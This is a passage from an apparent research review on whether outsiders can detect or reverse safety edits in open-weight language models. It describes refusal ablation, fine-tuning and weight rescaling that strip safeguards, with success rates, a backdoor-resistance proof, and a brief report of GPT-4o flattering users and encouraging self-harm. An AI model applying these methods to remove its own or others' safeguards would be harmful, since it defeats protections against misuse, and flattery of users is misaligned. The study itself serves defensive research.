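With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorized many training examples but did no better than guessing on new lists. Three published backdoor attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as triggers, showed the same match between attacker and defender.

The proof assumes that the defender has enough correctly labelled examples. These are hard to get when the trigger is secret, but much easier to get for refusal training, because an outsider can send the model requests and see which ones it refuses. So Kaneko's argument suggests that a developer who trains a model to refuse can't keep the general rule for refusing secret. A very narrow rule would be harder to discover, since the outsider might never ask about the right subject.

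Knowing the rule helps identify what an edit does, but doesn't help detect or reverse it. Kaneko explicitly separates reconstructing the rule from detecting a backdoor and from removing it. The argument also doesn't cover edits that set weights directly, such as ROSI and DDO. DDO trains its decoy directions but sets the neurons' weights by formula.

### Undetectable but removable

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a way to disable a backdoor without having to detect it. The user runs the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. This neutralizes any backdoor that relies on input changes much smaller than the noise. The protection fails if the attacker anticipates the noise and designs the backdoor to use larger changes.

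Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a developer can make a network resist gradient descent, the standard training method. The developer can rewrite any network with one extra layer, at a similar size, so that it gives the same outputs but the gradient of every loss function is zero. Training the rewritten network this way never changes its weights. Someone who holds the weights can still edit them directly, and the proof doesn't show that the rewriting is hard to notice. They left open whether a backdoor hidden from someone who has all the weights could also persist through training.

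To show that a safety edit is hard to undo, a developer would need a lower limit on the compute required to restore the original behaviour by any method. Experiments can't supply one, since every successful attack gives only an upper limit. For DDO on Llama-3, the full eight-round attack took 15 to 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU. Removing an edit also can't require more compute than training a comparable model without it, so a developer could at most hope to prove that no method works with much less than that.

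### Is it better to spread an edit out?

Muhamed and colleagues suggest that compact edits are easier to locate and target, while training can make refusal depend on many weights. Their comparison on Llama-3-8B includes four defences that use gradient training. RepBend, like Circuit Breakers, changes the model's activations on harmful content. ReFAT and LAT train the model to refuse while its activations are disturbed. The table gives the share of harmful requests answered after each attack.

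| Defence | Plain refusal ablation | Heretic | Repeated re-estimation, worst round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | 73% |
| DDO, one decoy per layer | 1.8% | 18.0% | – |
| DDO, eight groups of decoys | 0.1% | 22.7% | 65% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| LAT | 6.8% | 82.3% | – |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |

RepBend's result against Heretic supports the suggestion, but the other results don't. ReFAT and LAT gave almost no protection against Heretic, while DDO, which changes only a few neurons, did better than three of the four trained defences. In the INSEP experiments, six of the seven defences were trained and the other, AMRA, computes its edit directly, yet average harm under Heretic ranged from 0.081 for INSEP to 0.704 for ReFAT. Protection seems to depend more on what the developer trained the model to withstand than on how many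 weights changed.

Spreading an edit out should help more against methods that work on the weights than against methods that work on activations. The spectral test, deleting top components and comparing siblings all work best when an update is concentrated in a few directions, as LUNAR's is. But refusal ablation works on activations, so it can remove the effect of a widely spread edit without locating the changed weights.

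None of these comparisons isolates the effect of spreading an edit across more matrices, because the defences differ in their training objectives as well as in the weights they change. A direct test would train one defence several times with the same objective, let it change a different number of matrices each time, and run the same attacks on every version.

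## Does an outsider need to find the edit at all?

Refusal ablation removes a safeguard without locating the weights the developer changed. Fine-tuning can do the same when no single direction controls the behaviour. The outsider trains the released model on examples of the behaviour until it returns.

The toy matrix from the first section shows why this can work. For the input $x=(1,0,0)$, the original gave $y=(2,1,0)$ and the edited matrix gives $(3,1,2)$. Suppose someone knows the old output for this one input and trains the edited matrix to reduce the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert W'x-y\rVert^2$. The gradient is the error multiplied by the input, and subtracting it once gives a new matrix:

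$$(W'x-y)\,x^T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W'-(W'x-y)\,x^T=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2\\1&3&0\\0&5&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The new matrix returns $(2,1,0)$ for this input, as the original did, although four of its nine entries still differ from the original. The training needed no information about where the edit was. It corrected only what the example covered, so the input $(0,1,0)$ still gives the edited output. In a real network, many inputs share the same weights, so training on some examples can also restore behaviour on others.

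### Suppression and removal

How much knowledge comes back depends on whether the edit suppressed it or removed it. Suppressed knowledge is still in the network but no longer reaches the output. If the edit removed the knowledge, an outsider has to teach it to the model again.

Ideally, unlearning produces the model that would have resulted from training without the unwanted text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a way to test this by fine-tuning the unlearned model on harmless text that doesn't contain the removed material. A model that never saw the material shouldn't be able to produce it afterwards, but unlearned models often can. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concludes that no existing method reliably matches retraining without the text.

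Many artificial neurons pass on a signal only if it exceeds a threshold. In the small network studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), suppression could leave a useful signal below the threshold, where it didn't show in the output. Restoring the old threshold exposed part of the signal, but this required a copy saved before the suppression. An outsider has no such copy, though training can also move thresholds.

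Training can even partly reverse an edit that nobody has located. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased concepts from small networks and then trained the networks on unrelated data. The weights consistently moved back along the line of the erasure, which random drift doesn't explain well.

A developer can remove knowledge from a model if they are willing to destroy enough of the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) compared 12 unlearning methods on classifiers and found that most only suppressed the class they were meant to remove. One method that resets whole layers left nothing to restore, but doing that to a finished language model would probably wreck it.

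### Which kinds of forgetting are reversible?

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made language models forget scientific abstracts and computer code, then retrained them briefly. They call forgetting catastrophic if accuracy on other text also collapses, and reversible if retraining nearly restores accuracy on the forgotten text. A developer of safety edits wants forgetting that is neither catastrophic nor reversible.

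Most of the tests used Yi-6B, which originally scored 78.9% on the text to forget and 65.5% on the text to retain. The table shows scores before and after retraining for two unlearning methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and RMU scrambles the model's activations on that text.

| Method and strength | Text to forget | Text to retain |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, mild | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% |
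| Gradient ascent, strong | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% |
| RMU, mild | 48.9% → 79.8% | 58.6% → 64.6% |
| RMU, medium | 22.1% → 78.5% | 38.5% → 63.8% |
| RMU, strong | 2.3% → 45.5% | 5.1% → 56.8% |

Only the two strong versions resisted retraining, and both ruined the model. Nobody would release a model that scores 5.1% on the text it should retain, and even then, more than half of RMU's effect was reversible.

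These results may overstate how much knowledge had survived. The retraining used the forgotten text itself, so the model could have learned some of it anew. Where unlearning had badly damaged the model, part of the gain may also come from recovering general language ability. Comparing the results with those from a model that had never seen the text would show how much these effects matter, but training one from scratch is very expensive.

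Xu and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, starting with a version of Yi-6B that scored 0% on the forgotten text. The left column gives this amount as a share of the amount forgotten.

| Amount of data | Trained on the forgotten text | Trained on retained text | Trained on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
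| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

The model can't have learned the forgotten abstracts from unrelated text, so the 65.7% must come from something it still had, whether specific memories or general skill.

On the same model, gentler methods (rephrased prompts, jailbreaks, worked examples and coarser rounding of the weights) restored at most 0.03% accuracy. But this model had forgotten so much that it could barely write, so it wouldn't answer any prompt well. The result doesn't imply that prompting fails on a model good enough to release.

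Xu and colleagues came closest to the ideal with a method that changes only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the forgotten text from 78.9% to 37.8%, and training on retained text brought back only 9 points. In a stronger version, training on unrelated text recovered less than 4 of the 51 points lost. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the caution is justified because neither test retrained the model on the forgotten text. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of that text was enough to restore performance. Accuracy on retained text also fell by 10 to 14 points.

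Developers can also prepare a model to resist retraining. The method in *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) simulates retraining during unlearning and trains the model to keep suppressing the answers after it is retrained. It reduced recovery under harmful retraining by an average of 28.8 percentage points.

### Predicting recovery from activations

Xu and colleagues looked for signs inside the model that would predict whether retraining works. For each layer of the original model, they found the two directions along which its activations vary most. They then measured how far unlearning moved the average activation in that plane. With $\Delta_{1,i}$ and $\Delta_{2,i}$ for the two shifts at layer $i$ of $L$, the mean PCA distance is

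$$\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sqrt{\Delta_{1,i}^2+\Delta_{2,i}^2}$$

Three other measures support it. The first is the cosine between the main direction before and after unlearning. The second, centred kernel alignment, compares which inputs the two versions treat as similar. The third, Fisher information, measures how sensitive the predictions are to each weight.

After gradient ascent, two versions of Yi-6B recovered from distances of about 10 and 12, while one at 133 didn't. The distance a model can recover from depends on the model and the unlearning method. Another version of Yi-6B recovered fully from 31.7, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct hardly recovered from 33.9. The Llama model recovered from 2.6 after gradient ascent, but only reached 43.6% accuracy from 1.3 after NPO.

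All four measures compare the unlearned model with the original. A developer can compute them before release, but an outsider with only the edited weights can't, and would have to try retraining to find out.

### The safety gap

Refusal training is a clearer case of suppression because it isn't meant to remove knowledge. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured the effect of undoing this training. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the difference in this product between the model without its safeguards and the model as released.

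Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using fine-tuning or refusal ablation. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while the stripped models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. Because larger models were more accurate, the gap between released and stripped models, measured as accuracy multiplied by compliance, widened with size. For example, at 95% compliance, the smallest stripped model would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81. The gap also grew with size in the Qwen-2.5 family.

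The product is a rough proxy. A model that always complied but knew nothing would score 0.25 by guessing, so comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute values. The tested models also had ordinary safety training, with no separate edit and no special protection against fine-tuning.

### The case of gpt-oss-20b-base

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a model trained to reason step by step and refuse unsafe requests, without releasing its base model. VentureBeat (2025) reported that within two weeks the researcher Jack Morris had published a version that writes like a base model. Morris guessed that most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights and that a small low-rank update might restore the base model's way of writing. The update had 0.3% as many parameters as the model, and Morris trained it on ordinary web text for four days using eight data-centre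 GPUs.

The new model continued text freely and answered requests that OpenAI's version refuses. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried. It could still respond like a polite chatbot when given a prompt laid out as a conversation.

Critics on Hacker News objected that this was an ordinary fine-tune and that Morris had not "extracted" anything. One argued that the update had only stopped the model from treating every prompt as part of a chat, leaving intact what it had learned about being an assistant. On Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b-base* page, Morris also describes it as a LoRA fine-tune. Morris said the project had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", not its weights.

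Of the five tasks, Morris achieved only behavioural recovery, and only in part. Everyone knew that OpenAI had trained the model further, so there was nothing to detect. Morris chose which layers to train in order to keep the update small, so that choice doesn't show where OpenAI's changes are. Outsiders also can't measure the remaining error, because they don't have the true base model. Exact weight recovery would be especially hard here. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, over 90% of the parameters use a format with about four bits each, which discards much of the detail in the original numbers.

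### Does removing information guarantee slow recovery?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that truly removing information, rather than suppressing it, does not guarantee that recovery will be hard. The paper measures information using mutual information, which is zero when a model's output gives no clue to the right answer.

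Suppose the input $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$ and the right answer is $X$ itself. The model outputs $aX$, and the developer releases it with $a=0$. It outputs 0 for every input, so nobody can learn anything about the answers from it. An outsider now trains it to reduce the squared error:

$$\tfrac12(aX-X)^2=\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

At $a=0$ the gradient is $-1$. One step of size 1 moves $a$ to 1, and the model is then right every time. The released model's output contained no information, but its input was already in a form that made the task trivial to learn. Similarly, a language model without hazardous knowledge might retain the chemistry and reading skills that would let it learn that knowledge quickly.

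A second example shows how two models that behave identically can respond differently to training. Suppose the output is $abX$, and one model is released at $a=0,\ b=1$ and another at $a=0,\ b=0$. Both always output 0. The gradient is $(ab-1)b$ for $a$ and $(ab-1)a$ for $b$. One training step again gives a perfect answer in the first model, but both gradients are zero in the second, so training never changes its weights. However, someone who holds the weights could set $b$ to 1 by hand, which leaves the outputs unchanged and makes the second model as easy to train as the first.

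A developer or an attacker can similarly rescale some of a language model's matrices against each other without changing any output. Rosati and colleagues tried this on two 6.9-billion-parameter models from the *Deep Ignorance* project, one originally trained on unfiltered text and the other on text without hazardous biology. They trained both models on biology questions, with three runs each.

| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions | Final accuracy on new questions |
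|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 42.7% |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's resistance on the training questions. On new questions, the filtered model stayed six points behind the unfiltered one, but with so few runs that difference could be chance. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once you account for rescaling, which is a strong conclusion to draw from these figures. In a single comparison on a small BERT model that had undergone unlearning, rescaling cut recovery from 280 training steps to 25.

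Removal may still slow an attack in practice. But to guarantee slow recovery, a developer would have to limit how fast any permitted training can progress, including training that starts after a rescaling.

### What finding the edit would add

An outsider who can retrain a model may still gain from understanding the edit. The best-measured benefit is less damage to other abilities. Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of Llama's answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, while refusal ablation left quality almost unchanged. But ablation relies on knowing how refusal works and doesn't locate an edit. The repeated attacks on decoy-defended Llama also suggest that ablation's advantage may shrink on protected models.

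Ablation also takes less compute, because it requires no training. But these studies didn't compare the time it takes to find and reverse an edit with the time it takes to retrain the same model to the same result. The search could easily take longer than retraining if the edit is well hidden.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, training on the forgotten text restored slightly more accuracy than training on ten times as much unrelated text. *BLUR* (2025) found that retraining works better when its data overlaps more with what the developer removed. Identifying the removed topic should therefore help an outsider choose better data and use less of it. The reduction would probably be smaller than in Xu and colleagues' test, which used the exact forgotten text. Someone who already has the exact hazardous text has less need for the model.

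Retraining alone doesn't reveal what the developer removed, since the outsider sees a change only on the subjects they test. Mou and colleagues directly measured how well attacks identify what was removed, and the attacks worked far better with a separate adapter than in the case closest to a merged release. Retraining could also help an outsider find the edit. If it moves language models back along the edit, as it did with the small networks, the difference between the retrained and released weights would point partly towards the edit, but this hasn't been tested.

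## What should this change about releasing open-weight models?

A developer who publishes an edited model should expect some outsiders to get the original behaviour back, whether or not they find the edit. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome. The release decision therefore depends first on how dangerous the model would be without its edit.

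### Testing the model without its edit

The developer can measure what an outsider would gain by reversing a safety edit more easily than anyone else, because they still have the original checkpoint. Testing it for hazardous abilities shows what an outsider would gain by recovering the original weights perfectly. An attacker could go further by removing the refusals that came from ordinary chat training or by teaching the model new skills, so the developer should test those versions too. In the safety-gap experiments, removing refusals left the models' hazardous knowledge almost intact.

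OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two versions of the larger model that the company deliberately made dangerous and kept private. OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. It then trained one version to browse the web and answer questions about biological threats, using data from human experts, and trained the other on hacking challenges. OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a large computing budget.

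Neither version reached "High" capability under OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, every model scored below the 80th-percentile human expert (36.4%) on a test of finding errors in unpublished lab procedures, but above the 80th-percentile expert on a multiple-choice test of hands-on knowledge. Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations about the method, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

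OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already do with existing open models. On most biology tests, at least one of those models came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. On the long-form questions about biological threats, the existing models were tested without web browsing or adversarial fine-tuning, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little.

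The case for releasing gpt-oss didn't depend on its refusals staying intact, which is the main strength of this approach. But OpenAI set the threshold itself and fine-tuned only the larger of the two models. The tests also show only what one training method achieved in 2025, and because the weights are still public, later attackers may be able to use better methods and data on them.

Few other developers report anything similar. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, one (gpt-oss) reported tests of a tampered model, and none described training the model to resist tampering. Some developers may have taken such steps without reporting them.

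Casper and colleagues recommend testing against the full range of changes an outsider could make, including fine-tuning, editing the weights, steering the activations, pruning, merging with other models, and rounding the weights more coarsely. Most research has tested only fine-tuning. They also warn against judging resistance by the number of training steps alone, because thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

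In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published an overview of ways to manage the risks of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues list tampering evaluations among the measures it covers and say that no standard procedure for these tests exists yet.

Governments also test open models themselves. In July 2026 the institute and its US counterpart published a joint study of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a computer network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026). Someone who fine-tuned K3 for hacking might get further, so the score is best read as a minimum.

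ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. If publishing weights counted as an export, a developer might need to show what the model can do after modification.

### Filtering before training or editing afterwards

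If tests show that the original model is too dangerous, a developer can train a new one on data without the hazardous material. The new model has no earlier version with the dangerous knowledge, so outsiders have no edit to detect or reverse and have to supply the knowledge themselves.

The available evidence favours filtering training data over adding safeguards after training as a way to keep harmful technical knowledge out of a model. Casper and colleagues report that some filtered models withstood thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. The best safeguards added after training withstood only several hundred when outsiders tested them. One filtering procedure used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

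Filtering is less effective for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It also failed in one test on gpt-oss, so the details of the procedure seem to matter. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, such as a chapter from a textbook. Rosati and colleagues also found that rescaling the weights can undo much of a filtered model's resistance.

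Filtering training data works best before pretraining, while a developer can edit a finished model after discovering a problem. Developers can combine the two methods, and OpenAI used both filtering and refusal training for gpt-oss.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, shows how much a later filter can achieve. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's hacking ability rose with this training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

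The company then measured how often the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

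The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. General coding skill probably accounts for much of the rest, and a developer can't filter that skill out of a model meant for programmers. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate the skills for attacking computer systems from those for defending them.

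Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond anything already available. By its own figures, the cuts mattered for this aim because without them K3.1 Pro would have scored above DeepSeek's open model instead of below it. But the benchmark is internal and the uncut version is private, so outsiders can't check the 9.5-point difference. The comparison also doesn't measure how quickly someone could restore the missing skill by training the released model on security tasks.

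### Publishing the original

Publishing a model's exact original weights makes it trivial to detect, locate and undo a safety edit. Editing a model that is already public can still protect ordinary users, who mostly run what they download, but it can't keep the old behaviour from someone who wants it.

Withholding the original model protects only what an attacker cannot recover from the edited version. If brief retraining restores nearly everything the edit removed, withholding the original adds little protection.

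Publishing an earlier base model, from before chat training, is a smaller risk because subtracting its weights from the released model's doesn't isolate the safety edit. The difference also includes the changes from chat training. Hurtado could spot one ablation by comparing a model with its pretrained base, but that is weak evidence about edits that add safety.

Withholding the original model also keeps researchers from measuring what an edit did, because they need a version without the edit for comparison. A developer could lend the original to a few trusted auditors. OpenAI did something comparable when it gave its outside reviewers unpublished details of the fine-tuning data.

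### Disclosing the method

Keeping the editing method secret can make an edit harder for outsiders to reverse. In the work on planted facts, the right number of singular components to delete varied enormously between editing methods, so someone who doesn't know the method has to search for a good setting and may not recognize it. The evidence is moderate because it comes from fact edits rather than safety edits, and editing software tends to use predictable defaults.

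Secrecy does much less to protect against attacks that ignore the edit, such as retraining and repeated refusal ablation.

But secrecy makes it harder for independent researchers to test a safeguard properly, and developers' own tests tend to be too optimistic. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial training examples, yet outside testers have broken even purpose-built defences within several hundred steps. Steps and examples are different units, but the pattern of overly optimistic results is consistent. Some large developers also discourage outside testing through licence terms or technical obstacles.

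A safeguard that depends on keeping its method secret may fail all at once and permanently if someone works out the method. Cryptographers usually publish their algorithms and keep only a key secret, which they can replace if it leaks. A safety edit has no key to replace, outsiders already have all the edited weights, and the developer can't change the copies that people have downloaded.

On balance, it is better for developers to disclose the general method, the subjects it covers and the results of attacks on it. They have the strongest reason to withhold the exact list of what they removed, because that list could direct people to dangerous material.

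Disclosure matters especially if the developer plants false information in a model. Casper and colleagues describe proposals to do this for hazardous procedures. A biologist with a legitimate question could mistake a false answer for fact unless the developer says which subjects are unreliable.

Cryptographic proofs of training may eventually let a developer prove, without revealing every detail, that they applied a specific safety procedure or excluded specific data. These proofs currently require far too much computation for large models, and they wouldn't show that the procedure worked.

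### Checking that an edit is still there

Being able to detect a safety edit helps people who want to keep it. Many people modify and share open models, and someone who downloads a modified copy may want to know whether it still has its safeguards. If the file should be identical to the developer's release, a checksum (a short code computed from the file) can show whether it is. But any fine-tuning or rounding changes the checksum, even if the safeguard is intact.

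A hosting platform is much better placed to audit modified copies than an outsider is to reverse the edit, because it has the official edited model as an exact reference and can use audits that fail without one. Google's scanner AMS could compare the copy's activations with the official model's, and Hurtado's audit could examine the difference between their weights.

These audits aren't accurate enough to justify removing flagged copies automatically. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 modified copies, 100 of which have lost their safeguards. At the rates Hurtado measured, the audit would catch 90 of those 100 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 900, so more than half of its warnings would be false. The platform could still use the audit to choose which copies to test with harmful requests. An uploader who knows how the audit works can evade it, so a copy that passes isn't necessarily safe.

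The platform must also know which official model to compare each copy with. If uploaders name the parent model, each copy needs one comparison. If they don't, the number of comparisons grows quickly, since comparing 3,000 models with one another takes about 4.5 million. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks in the weights as another way to identify a model, but common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and rounding can make current watermarks undetectable.

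Developers can help by publishing the readings that a standard scan should give for an intact copy. This matters most for defences like INSEP, which someone scanning the model without those readings could mistake for missing safety training.

### What a developer can't take back

In April 2025, when outside tests found that an updated GPT-4o was flattering users and encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't do that with downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say had more than three million downloads a month. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute as calling the growing hacking ability of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

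Releasing open-weight models also has substantial benefits. Researchers without access to a leading laboratory can study the models in detail, and nearly all the experiments on finding and reversing edits used open models. Organizations can run the models on their own computers, which OpenAI argues could help with health care where privacy or cost rules out an online service. Moonshot argues that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review. Wide access also keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

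The harm a release adds depends on what people can already get. The Decoder reports that the institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. Holding back a model may therefore delay a capability by only months if another developer publishes something similar.

If every developer uses that argument, each can publish a slightly stronger model because the last release was nearly as strong, and these small increases can add up to a large one. Moonshot also justified its release partly by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models, but a closed model's owner can monitor its users and withdraw the model.

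Releasing a model in stages gives the developer more time to reverse some decisions. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in its apps and online service on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available. That left less than two weeks to find problems while Moonshot could still fix them for everyone. A longer trial can also mean the developer has to publish fewer corrected versions later, which matters if those versions share a secret base.

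### One unpublished base and three variants

Suppose a developer has an unpublished base $W$ and plans three safety-edited variants, for general use, programming and medicine. The simplest approach is to train a separate low-rank update for each, giving $W+M_1$, $W+M_2$ and $W+M_3$. In theory, three sufficiently different variants are enough to determine $W$, and Horwitz and colleagues used 5 to 12. If the developer later publishes a corrected version of each, trained from the same base, outsiders will have six. The evidence is strong for precisely stored weights and separate low-rank updates, but nobody has reported a test on coarsely rounded weights or real safety edits.

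A better plan is to make one safety edit $C$ first and build every variant on the result:

$$W+C+N_1,\qquad W+C+N_2,\qquad W+C+N_3$$

Comparing these variants can reveal only $W+C$, which still contains the safety edit. The developer must also build later corrections on $W+C$. If they instead train two replacement edits from $W$, outsiders could eventually recover three differently edited bases and use them to solve for $W$.

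The variants also need comparable restrictions. If the medical model retains virology knowledge that was removed from the other two, people who want that knowledge will download the medical model. The developer should judge the release by its least restricted variant.

Whether any of this protects the public depends on the tests. Suppose the developer multiplies accuracy on hazardous questions by the rate of compliance, as in the safety-gap experiments, and won't accept a result above 0.40. They attack the planned variants and the original in every way they can. Here are three possible outcomes:

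| Best attack on the variants | Best attack on the original | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.70 | Keep all the weights private, or train a new model on filtered data |
| 0.35 | 0.70 | Consider publishing, but only with the shared edit and no variants made directly from $W$ |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | Publish; recovery of the original would add little |

The choice of plan matters only in the second case, which is also the riskiest to act on. The 0.35 is the best result from the developer's own attacks, and someone may find a better attack after the weights are public.
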